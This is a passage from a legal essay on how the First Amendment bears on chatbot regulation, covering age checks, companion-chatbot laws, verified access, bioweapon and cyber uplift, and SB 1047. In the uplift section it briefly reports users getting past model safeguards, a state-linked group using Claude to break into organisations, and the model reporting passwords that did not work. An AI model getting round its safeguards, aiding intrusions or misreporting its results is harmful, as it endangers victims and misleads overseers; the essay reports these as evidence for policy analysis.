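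The pause may also apply only to xAI, so other companies that offer image generators may still have to comply. xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself, and since Trump v. CASA (2025) federal courts have generally had to limit injunctions to the parties who sued. As with SB 243, an order against state officials would not directly stop private lawsuits.

xAI told the court that it would have "no practical choice but to restrict Grok Imagine's image-editing features" once the law took effect, and MPR News reported that it planned to suspend features for users in Minnesota. In early August Techdirt could find no announcement of any change. By September the headline of eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* treated the change as a fact. The loss to users depends on how the company did it. xAI has said that it can switch off the nudifying function separately,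 which would cost users little lawful speech. If it disabled the editing of all photographs of people, Minnesotans also lost the ability to restore old family portraits, one of the uses xAI describes in its complaint.

The October order allows xAI to restore whatever it removed but does not require it to. The company may prefer to wait, because if Minnesota eventually wins, the state might seek penalties for images made during the pause. In Edgar v. MITE (1982), the Supreme Court left open whether a state can do that.

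## Restricting access by age, identity or licence

An access restriction leaves the output available to anyone who can prove that they qualify for it, whereas Minnesota's nudification law denies the banned images to everyone. If California replaced its filter on self-harm content with an age check, the novelist could upload her driving licence and get the diary she asked for. She would lose less speech than she does now, but every other adult user would have to prove their age too, including people who never mention suicide.

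### What an age check costs adults

The most serious drawback of these restrictions is the loss of anonymity. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Fewer cases protect anonymous readers, though the Court struck down the request card in Lamont for a related reason. The closest precedent for an online check is Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC (1996). Congress had made cable companies block indecent programmes on certain channels until a subscriber asked for them in writing, and the companies could take thirty days to respond. The Court struck the rule down, partly because subscribers might fear for their reputations if a company's list of names got out.

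The America First Policy Institute, which wants every chatbot to require an account, doubts that this reasoning applies to AI. It argues that people value anonymity because they fear retaliation or ostracism from other people, and that they have little or no such fear when they talk only to a robot. But the company running the chatbot usually keeps a record of the conversation, which employees, hackers or a court may later read. John Coleman, a lawyer at FIRE, asks in *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (Blaze Media, 2026) whether someone in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if she had to identify herself first.

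Checks also take time and money, and they exclude some adults by mistake. Suppose 10 million adults use a chatbot. If an age check wrongly fails 2% of them, the chatbot loses 200,000 adults. If 10% of the rest leave rather than upload a document, it loses another 980,000. I made up these rates, but companies do expect age checks to put people off. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor told a Nebraska court that they would make a "significant number of prospective users" decline to join.

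A company may also withdraw its service rather than run the checks. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 instead of verifying their ages, so adults there lost access to the site even if they were willing to show identification.

### Packingham and Brown

Two Supreme Court decisions limit what a state can do with such a restriction, one for adults and one for minors.

North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social media sites that children could join. The state convicted Lester Packingham, a registered offender, over a Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), the Court reversed the conviction without dissent. It assumed that the law was content-neutral and applied only intermediate scrutiny, but the law still failed. North Carolina could have punished offenders for contacting children, but this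 law also cut them off from news, job advertisements and political debate.

The America First Policy Institute replies that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary, because users do not debate their neighbours there. The distinction is fair, but the Court in Packingham was also concerned about access to knowledge, which is a large part of what chatbots provide. The decision would be a strong precedent against a law that kept a class of adults off chatbots altogether, but a weaker one against an age check, which most adults can pass.

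Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) established how much of this protection extends to minors. In Ginsberg v. New York (1968), the Court had let states stop shops from selling minors sexual material that was obscene for them, even if adults had a right to buy it. California wanted the same power over violent video games. The Court refused to extend Ginsberg beyond sexual material, holding that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

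California also said that its law helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The Court doubted that a state may punish a shop for selling protected speech to a child just in case the child's parents object. It also thought that allowing parents to buy the games undermined the state's case, because a legislature that considered the games dangerous would not let a child have them just because one parent approved. A legislature could avoid this objection by not allowing parental consent, but its law would then restrict more speech.

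### Age checks for pornography

In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law on pornographic websites. The law applies to commercial sites if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must check visitors' ages using a government identity document or data such as mortgage or employment records, and they may not keep the identifying information.

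Pornography that is obscene for minors is often protected speech for adults, and the law applied because of a site's content. Under the usual rules, that would have meant strict scrutiny. Justice Thomas's majority opinion reached intermediate scrutiny in four steps:

1. Under Ginsberg, a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them.
2. A power includes the ordinary means of using it, and checking age is an ordinary means. Texas also requires proof of age for alcohol, tobacco and tattoos.
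3. Adults therefore have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without proving their age.
4. The law burdens adults' speech only incidentally, because it aims at something the First Amendment does not protect, namely minors' access.

Thomas distinguished Reno, Playboy and Ashcroft as cases about laws that banned speech to adults or came close to doing so. The law in Ashcroft, for instance, offered age checks only as a defence for a website facing prosecution. He also rejected the rational basis test, because Texas's age check burdens adults. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead, and Texas won fairly easily because it did not have to show that filters on children's devices would work less well.

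Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, rejected the third step. She argued that requiring adults to identify themselves before they can see protected speech, because of its content, directly burdens their rights. She would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought Texas might still have won.

The first step is missing for a general-purpose chatbot, because minors have a right to most of what it tells them about algebra, elections or grief, whereas they have no right to pornography. If a state cannot keep a sixteen-year-old from those answers, it cannot defend an age check as a means of doing so. Paxton would fit a chatbot built to write pornography much better. Even then, Texas's one-third rule would be hard to apply, because the proportion of sexual material depends on what users ask for.

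The America First Policy Institute accepts that most AI applications do not mainly distribute obscenity, and that lawmakers would need to identify some other traditional power. It suggests the power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices. That power might support rules on subscriptions or data collection. Brown is an obstacle to using it to keep children from the conversation itself, because the law struck down in that case also restricted sales to children.

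Its better argument is that a law covering every chatbot, regardless of topic, would be content-neutral and so would get intermediate scrutiny even if Paxton did not apply.

### Four rulings from 2026

Lower courts have since considered age checks and parental consent for social media and app stores, with conflicting results.

Ohio requires a parent's consent before a child under sixteen can open an account on many social media sites. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, decided on June 18, 2026, two of the three judges on a Sixth Circuit panel ruled for the state, but there was no majority for the view that the law satisfies strict scrutiny. Judge Clay thought that strict scrutiny applied and that the law passed it. In his view, Ohio wanted parents involved because unsupervised use was itself the danger, not because it was choosing which ideas children could see. Judge Batchelder doubted that strict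 scrutiny was appropriate and did not decide whether the law would survive it. She ruled for Ohio because NetChoice had not shown, as *Moody* requires, that the law's unconstitutional applications outweighed its constitutional ones.

Clay and Batchelder did agree that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users. Clay explained that the companies profit from children's attention, so a well-informed child might not want what the companies want. Judge Ritz, dissenting, pointed out that the beer seller in Craig v. Boren also had a profit motive. He added that children who had to sue for themselves could lose the anonymity they were trying to protect. He would have struck the law down, partly because a parent consents only once and need not supervise anything afterwards. Calvert (2026) calls the decision "an unusual setback" for NetChoice and argues in *Flawed Appellate Decision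 Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that a higher court should overturn it.

If other courts follow Clay, companion chatbot companies will find it harder to assert minors' rights than Character Technologies did in Garcia. They should find it easier to assert the rights of adults like the novelist. Clay called the conflict of interest in his case unique, and Ohio's lawyer had said that the law relies on users to state their own age, so adults had little reason to object.

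Nine days later, in *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska blocked the main parts of a state law that required age checks for everyone who opened a social media account and a parent's consent for anyone under eighteen. The court found the law content-based because it exempted websites that mainly provide career development. A platform could have escaped the law by switching to career advice, even if it kept every addictive feature. The state's expert blamed personalised feeds for harming teenagers' mental health, but the law also covered platforms without them. The judge thought the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. He left in force a requirement that parents be able to read their children's messages.

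California's SB 976 bars platforms from sending personalised feeds to minors without a parent's consent. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on August 5 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's key provisions, holding that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of users' interests. Davila contrasted this with a platform's decision to bar self-harm content, which he considered a value judgement. A chatbot company could cite that contrast to defend its own refusals, but a state might call the chatbot's answers a mirror of the user's prompts. The comparison is imperfect, because a feed selects existing posts while a chatbot writes new text. Meta, TikTok and YouTube were claiming the feeds as their own expression, so the ruling did not depend on what users have a right to receive.

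A Texas law requires app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads any app, which would include a chatbot app. Users challenged the law themselves, through two individual students and a youth group called Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, and a technology trade group brought a separate case. A trial judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it "prohibits minors from participating in the democratic exchange of views online", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026).

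In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit put that ruling on hold on June 4. The court reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. On that view, the law regulated commercial speech at most, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between the rule and its aim. The order does not discuss the students' right to receive what the apps contain. This seems a serious omission, since a bookshop's sales are also commercial transactions, yet courts do not treat the books as advertising. AP reported that Justice Alito refused on July 6 to block the law during the appeal, but his refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

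| Law | Who sued | Result so far | Part played by users' rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio, social media accounts | Trade group | State won | Two judges would not let the group assert minors' rights; the dissenter relied on them |
| Nebraska, social media accounts | Trade group | Age checks and parental consent blocked | Central, because the law kept minors from protected speech |
| California, personalised feeds | Meta, TikTok and YouTube | Injunction refused | None, because the companies claimed the feeds as their own speech |
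| Texas, app stores | Students and a trade group | In force during the appeal | The students asserted their own rights, but the court treated downloads as commerce |

Only the Nebraska ruling was based on users' rights, and the judge left open whether NetChoice had standing to bring claims on users' behalf. He considered their rights anyway, because a facial challenge requires a court to consider everyone the law affects. The Texas case shows that users who sue on their own behalf avoid the standing dispute but can still lose if a court thinks the law regulates something other than speech. The two students in that case appear only by their initials, which suggests that young users can sue without giving up all their anonymity.

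### Companion chatbots and the GUARD Act

The laws on companion chatbots differ mainly in how much a company must find out about its users.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has extra rules for users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Because these rules apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, it does not have to ask adults for proof of age. Connecticut's act also covers users the operator has reason to believe are under eighteen. A cautious operator might therefore check everyone's age, even though the act's age limit covers only minors.

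The federal GUARD Act (S. 3062) would require age checks outright. According to Coleman, Americans would have to create accounts and prove their ages before using a chatbot, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the owners proved their ages, then recheck ages periodically. Violations could cost up to $100,000 each. The version that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would also bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, other emotional interaction or therapy.

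The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2026, but it still needed votes in the full Senate and the House. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a rival chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four child-safety proposals, setting up a conflict with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

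The GUARD Act's account and age checks do not depend on what users discuss, so courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would point to the deaths of children like Sewell Setzer. Opponents would answer that most adults who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a tax rule pose no risk to children, and that Congress could require checks only for companion features. Another option is software that estimates age from a user's behaviour, which OpenAI has begun to use. Most adults would not have to upload documents, but some would still have to prove their age, and the company would have to study how users write.

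The ban on AI companions for minors would probably get strict scrutiny, because it applies to chatbots that talk in a particular way. Under Brown, Congress could not restrict emotional conversation just by declaring it unsuitable for the young. Congress would have better evidence from chat transcripts than California had for video games. But a flat ban would also keep a lonely fifteen-year-old from using a well-designed, harmless companion, and challengers could cite the safeguards in Connecticut's act as an example of a narrower rule.

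An exemption based on what a product discusses could make the whole law content-based, as Nebraska's did. SB 243 already has this problem because it exempts a video game's chatbot only if, among other things, the chatbot cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies are trying to get key products exempted from state rules. If one company wins such an exemption, it could help another defeat the law in court.

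*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms as alternatives. These would burden adults less than universal checks. But parental controls do little for a child whose parents do not know which chatbot the child uses, and this was one of Ohio's main arguments for requiring consent.

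### Verified access for biology and cybersecurity

AI companies already restrict some functions to approved adults. Typically, an applicant gives the company evidence of who they are and what work they do. If the company approves, it relaxes certain filters for that account, so the model answers requests it would refuse from an unverified user. The company then keeps monitoring the account for misuse.

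Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders is limited to organisations. OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, also lets individuals apply by verifying their identity. For biology, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) described a special access programme that gave vetted life science institutions a less restricted model.

These programmes raise no First Amendment problem as long as they are voluntary. A state could make them compulsory in two ways, each with a different difficulty.

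The government could order companies to serve qualified researchers. This would help listeners, but companies could object that the order compels them to speak, as they could with any other order to answer.

A state could also forbid companies to give certain answers to anyone without a credential. It would probably compare this rule to the federal law that requires laboratories to register before they possess the most dangerous pathogens, and requires the people who handle them to pass a security check. But that law controls physical materials, while requiring a licence to read an explanation of how a virus enters a cell restricts speech because of its subject, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. Paxton would not lower the standard, because Ginsberg recognised a limit on minors' rights that does not generally apply to adults. The rule would be more likely to survive if it covered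 only answers that the First Amendment does not protect.

The state would also have to decide who issues the credentials. If officials did, they would learn who wanted to ask about dangerous viruses. The Court has also long distrusted licensing schemes that leave officials free to refuse whomever they like. In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988), it struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor that kind of discretion over permits for newspaper racks. If companies issued the credentials, they would have an incentive to reject doubtful applicants, since approving a terrorist would hurt them far more than turning away an amateur biologist.

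A law with published criteria, a deadline for decisions, an appeal and a way for people without an employer to apply would have the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. It would still exclude some people with good reasons to ask, such as a journalist checking a government's claims about a laboratory accident.

Existing programmes could also help a user who challenges a complete ban on some subject. If companies can already identify legitimate researchers reasonably well, the state would have to explain why the ban makes no exception for them.

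### Identity or topic

Rules based on who the user is block different people from receiving speech than rules based on what the user asks about. Some laws combine the two by requiring proof of age, identity or a licence only for certain subjects.

| | Rule based on topic | Rule based on identity | Proof of identity for one topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | A filter on self-harm content | An age check for every chatbot user | A credential for detailed virology answers |
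| Who loses speech | Everyone, but only on that topic | People who fail or avoid the check, on every topic | People who fail or avoid the check, on that topic |
| Effect on anonymity | None | Every user must give it up | Only people interested in the topic give it up, and the record reveals their interest |
| Likely scrutiny for adults | Strict | Intermediate, if the rule ignores what chatbots discuss | Strict, except for material that is obscene for minors |

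The level of scrutiny does not depend on how much speech is lost. A universal age check may get a more lenient test than a credential requirement for virology answers, which gets the stricter test, even though failing the age check blocks answers on every subject and lacking the credential blocks only those on virology. Packingham limits this mismatch because it shows that a content-neutral rule can fail intermediate scrutiny if it shuts a group of adults out completely.

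Different users would prefer different rules. The novelist, who plans to publish under her own name, would probably accept an age check to get her diary. Someone hiding from a violent husband might prefer a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide but did not require her to identify herself.

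## Rules against dangerous instructions and capabilities

The government's case for requiring an AI system to refuse is strongest when an answer could help someone kill thousands of people. Even then, the government cannot simply declare dangerous information unprotected. Americans may publish much that criminals could use, and when courts have allowed punishment for giving instructions, they have usually relied on what the speaker intended or knew. But a language model may have no intentions, and the company that runs it seldom knows about any particular answer.

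### When instructions lose protection

In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally about taking revenge on the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A chatbot's explanation of how a toxin works would almost never meet this test, because it contains no call to action and any attack would probably be months away.

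But Brandenburg was about advocacy, and courts often treat practical help with a crime differently. In Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice (1949), a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union peddlers, although agreeing to stop would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade. The Court upheld an order against the picketing because the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime.

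Lower courts have applied the same idea to people who tell others how to break the law. The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). In 1993 James Perry, hired by Mildred Horn's former husband, murdered Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. Perry had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin. Judge Luttig wrote for the Fourth Circuit that the First Amendment did not bar the suit.

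Paladin made the case unusually easy by agreeing that it had intended to help criminals, knew they would use the book, and had helped Perry. It did so to get a ruling on whether the First Amendment was a complete defence. Luttig added that the First Amendment might still bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information, since publishers who address large audiences could not tolerate that risk. An AI company that trains its model to refuse would-be murderers is in almost the opposite position from Paladin, because it is trying to prevent the kind of help that Paladin admitted it meant to give.

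One of the decisions Luttig relied on is closer to AI because the defendants had distributed software, which helped people record and analyse illegal bets. The Ninth Circuit found the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to be protected. A general-purpose model is much harder to describe this way, because crime accounts for very little of its use.

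Congress wrote a similar distinction into the law on bomb-making. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how First Amendment concerns helped to delay a response until 1999. The resulting statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It creates two crimes, each punishable by up to twenty years in prison:

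- giving out the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence; and
- giving it to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

An instructor can teach mining engineers how to use explosives, but would commit a crime by giving the same lesson to someone they know is planning a bombing.

The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) went further than any of these. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups, one Kurdish and one Tamil, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, so the Court should apply the O'Brien test for laws that burden expression incidentally.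 The Court instead required a more demanding standard, because the plaintiffs would break the law only by communicating a message.

The government still won, by six votes to three. The Court accepted Congress's finding that any help to such groups furthers their terrorism, since the groups could exploit the training or divert money they raised. It deferred to the government on facts about national security, where "conclusions must often be based on informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." It also held that a speaker must know that the group is a designated organisation or engages in terrorism, but need not intend to further its violence. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required the government to prove that the speaker knew or intended that the support would help the group's terrorist activities.

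The Court did not use the words "strict scrutiny" for its standard in *Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but in *Chiles* it said that decision had demanded strict scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026) quotes the passage. *Humanitarian Law Project* is therefore the best precedent for a government that wants to defend an AI safety law under strict scrutiny. But the material support law restricted whom the plaintiffs could help and left them free to say anything they liked about the two groups, or any other subject, as long as they spoke independently. A ban on dangerous answers restricts what anyone can learn from a model.

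| Rule | What the speaker must intend or know | Could it apply to an AI company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brandenburg | Intent to cause imminent crime | Almost never |
| Rice | Intent to help criminals, on the facts of that case | Only if the company built or sold the model for crime |
| Section 842(p), first offence | Intent that someone use the information for violence | Only in the same unusual case |
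| Section 842(p), second offence | Knowledge of a particular recipient's violent plan | Yes, if staff learn of the plan and keep serving the user |
| Humanitarian Law Project | Knowledge that the recipient is a terrorist group | Yes, if the company knowingly serves such a group |

### What could replace intent

Salib does not want courts to treat outputs as protected speech, partly because of these tests. Models produce dangerous answers that nobody intended, often after their developers have worked hard to prevent them. He also points out that safety rules have to apply long before harm is imminent.

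He is right that the tests fit badly, but the intent requirement also protects listeners. Under section 842(p), a student can read about explosives because her teacher has no criminal purpose, even if a terrorist could use the same chapter. A filter that cannot tell the two readers apart has to block both or neither. Any replacement for the intent requirement should give the student some protection.

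One replacement is knowledge about a particular user, as in the second offence under section 842(p). The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute applies to companies as well as individuals. If employees read a flagged conversation in which a user described a planned attack, and the company let the model keep helping, prosecutors would have a plausible case. This rule would barely affect innocent users, but it would miss users who hid their plans.

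Another possible replacement, which seems the most promising, is recklessness about the model. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish threats if the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. A legislature could similarly make a company liable for releasing a model without adequate safeguards after its own tests showed that the model gave substantial help with mass-casualty weapons. The company would object that general knowledge of possible misuse was not enough in Rice. But Luttig was worried about publishers who send the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot company can monitor conversations and give different users different answers.

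A legislature could also ignore the company's state of mind and base the rule only on whether an answer gives specific, substantial help that is not available elsewhere. This test is the most useful for preventing a catastrophe because it covers accidents, but it is also the furthest from existing law. The Court rarely recognises new categories of unprotected speech, so a law based only on the content of an answer would probably need to survive strict scrutiny.

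### What a model does and what it says

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who defended SB 1047 in Lawfare, would avoid most of these difficulties. They argue that a safety law regulates what a model can do and not what it expresses:

1. A law that restricts the release of dangerous model weights does so because of what the weights enable. No human wrote those numbers and no human can read them, so they convey no message.
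2. A law that requires safeguards on a model's answers is also aimed at a hazardous capability, and on Salib's premise the answers are generally nobody's expression either.
3. Courts have applied intermediate scrutiny to computer code that has both expressive and functional elements, such as programs for evading copyright protection.
4. Preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest, and a law limited to hazardous capabilities burdens little else.

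In his longer article, Salib relies on City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres (1986), in which the Court let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes and schools. The Court treated the rule as content-neutral because the city was trying to prevent crime in the neighbourhood, even though officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule. Salib says an AI safety law would be neutral in the same way, because the government would be trying to prevent mass death from disease, not to suppress the opinion that bioterrorism is good.

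The comparison has the same weakness as the professors' example of a ban on fires in a dry year, because a recipe for a weapon is dangerous only if a reader understands it. In Boos v. Barry (1988), three justices wrote that the effect of speech on its audience is not the kind of side effect that Renton allows a city to regulate. They lacked a majority on this point, but their view fits the logic of the cases better than Salib's reading does.

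*Humanitarian Law Project* is a more serious obstacle. Expert advice to a terrorist group also has a function, and the government was concerned about what the group could do with it. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless called the restriction content-based, because whether the plaintiffs could speak depended on what they said. In *Chiles*, the Court likewise rejected the argument that talk therapy was a "treatment" and so not speech. If a chatbot explains in English how to grow a virus, it is also giving help in words, and a ban on that help depends on their content.

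The function argument is much stronger when no person needs to read the output, as when an AI agent sends commands that shut down a hospital's computers. It also has some force for model weights, which nobody reads for information. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, though it probably protects text that people create with a model.

Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a law against generating instructions for drug-making or murder for hire has good support in existing doctrine, while a law on the size, design or release of language models should get strict scrutiny. In his view, the weights encode a huge collection of human speech that developers have selected and arranged, and it doesn't matter that people need a computer to make sense of them, since the same is true of a film on a disc. This reasonably answers the claim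 that weights are unprotected because they are unreadable. But a disc reproduces a particular film, while weights can produce text that nobody selected, so the comparison does not show that every restriction on weights is a restriction on speech.

He may also be too confident about instructions. He relies on lower court decisions that treated instructions as expressive conduct and applied the O'Brien test, an approach the government argued for and lost in *Humanitarian Law Project*. The decisions on tax evasion and murder for hire are better explained by the speakers' intent to help with a crime.

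### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 would have given courts a chance to settle this disagreement. The version the professors defended let developers certify that they had ruled out the most dangerous capabilities, but later amendments replaced the certification with a duty of reasonable care. The final bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm".

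The professors accepted that a law like this could keep a model off the market. If testers got a model to design a new biological weapon and the developer could not prevent this, the developer might have to shelve the model. The professors thought this would be constitutional, but that the case would be different if California rejected every developer's certification without reading it or set standards it knew nobody could meet.

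Some features of the bill would have helped the state defend it in court. It covered only models above thresholds of cost and computing power, which do not depend on what a model says. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But developers would still have had to block certain answers because of their content, and a judge who rejected the function argument would probably have applied strict scrutiny to that requirement.

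Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court decided the question. He objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The First Amendment was not among his main reasons.

California then took a different approach with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It is a disclosure law and does not require models to refuse anything. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with the governor removed that prohibition.

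SB 53 can still lead to refusals indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework says that its model will refuse to help with biological weapons, the state can enforce that commitment. The company would have a weak First Amendment objection. In Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the newspapers had taken on the restriction themselves. A user who wanted the answer would also struggle to attribute the refusal to the state, since the company chose what to promise.

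### How much do models help?

The strength of the government's interest depends on uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. If a model provides no uplift, refusing the request protects nobody. In biology, the evidence on uplift differs sharply between computer work and laboratory work.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

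Language models also help novices with planning and analysis. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The groups were small, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger protections. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of the participants with models reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards.

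The results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

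The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with either no benefit or a large one. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best available. A challenger would cite the trial as proof that the danger is speculative. The government could reply that it does not show what current models can do, or how much they would help someone who already has some training.

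In cybersecurity, the evidence includes real attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The model carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Capabilities then improved quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the test in April with Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working attacks. A model that can do this work by itself makes an unskilled attacker more capable, although the test did not measure uplift directly because it had no comparison group of people working without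 the model.

On this evidence, a government defending a cybersecurity rule can point to harm that has already happened, though it must still account for defenders who need the same answers. A government defending a biology rule must ask a court to act on a prediction. In *Brown*, the video game case, a prediction supported only by a correlation was not enough. The Court required less in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where it did not demand "hard proof" that teaching peaceful methods would lead to violence. Congress could probably rely on that deference if it passed an AI law to prevent terrorism. A state legislature would have a weaker claim to it, because the Court's reasons concerned national security and foreign affairs, which are mainly federal responsibilities.

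### Information already in textbooks

The Justice Department acknowledged in 1997 that anyone who wanted to make a bomb could easily find detailed instructions in legitimate reference books, in underground publications or on the internet. It still supported what became section 842(p), arguing that the availability of instructions elsewhere does not excuse someone who gives them to a bomber.

Whether information is already public matters much more when a law has no intent requirement. In Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name after the sheriff's department released it. The Court reasoned partly that punishing the press for repeating publicly available information was unlikely to protect anyone. Similarly, forbidding a model to repeat a paragraph that any library can supply would inconvenience users while only briefly delaying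 a determined attacker.

The government's best reply is that a model can do more than repeat paragraphs, because it can collect facts from hundreds of papers, leave out the mistakes and explain why a particular experiment failed. In a 1989 case about public access to FBI files, the Supreme Court recognised that a compilation of someone's criminal record can affect privacy more than the same records scattered among courthouses. That decision interpreted a disclosure statute and did not involve the right to publish, but the practical point applies here too. The virology test suggests that models can supply knowledge that even experts with internet access struggle to find.

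SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This protects ordinary teaching and most popular science. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a summary when each statement in it is publicly available but no single source has put them together.

A rule limited to help that isn't publicly available restricts the answers that tell listeners something new, and new scientific knowledge is among the most valuable things a model can offer. The rule is therefore easier to defend if it applies only to help with a weapon, not to every discovery that someone might misuse.

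### Two draft laws

Suppose Congress is considering two draft laws to prevent biological attacks. Draft A would bar all AI systems from answering questions about pathogens. Draft B would require developers to take reasonable measures to prevent their systems from giving substantial help, beyond what is publicly available, with making or using weapons capable of mass casualties. It would exempt help given to researchers whose identity and work the developer has verified.

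| Question | Draft A | Draft B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the government cause the refusal? | Yes | Yes if the law requires it, but less clearly if the company blocks more than it has to |
| Who has an interest in the answers? | Students, nurses, patients and almost everyone else | Mainly researchers without credentials, plus users whom filters block by mistake |
| Is the output speech that they have a right to receive? | Probably, though the Supreme Court has not decided | The same |
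| Does the law compel speech? | No, it mainly restricts it | No |
| How strict is the review? | Strict | Probably strict, unless the court accepts the function argument |
| Is the law narrowly tailored? | No | Possibly |
| What would a court strike down? | The whole law | Particular applications, if any |

Draft A would not be narrowly tailored. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, but the law would stop a nurse from asking which antibiotic treats a throat infection and a parent from asking how measles spreads. The uplift studies offer no evidence that such answers help terrorists, and the same facts would still be available in biology textbooks. Nearly all of the law's applications would be unconstitutional, so a facial challenge should succeed even under Moody's demanding test. Draft A would probably fail even if a court accepted the function argument and applied intermediate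 scrutiny.

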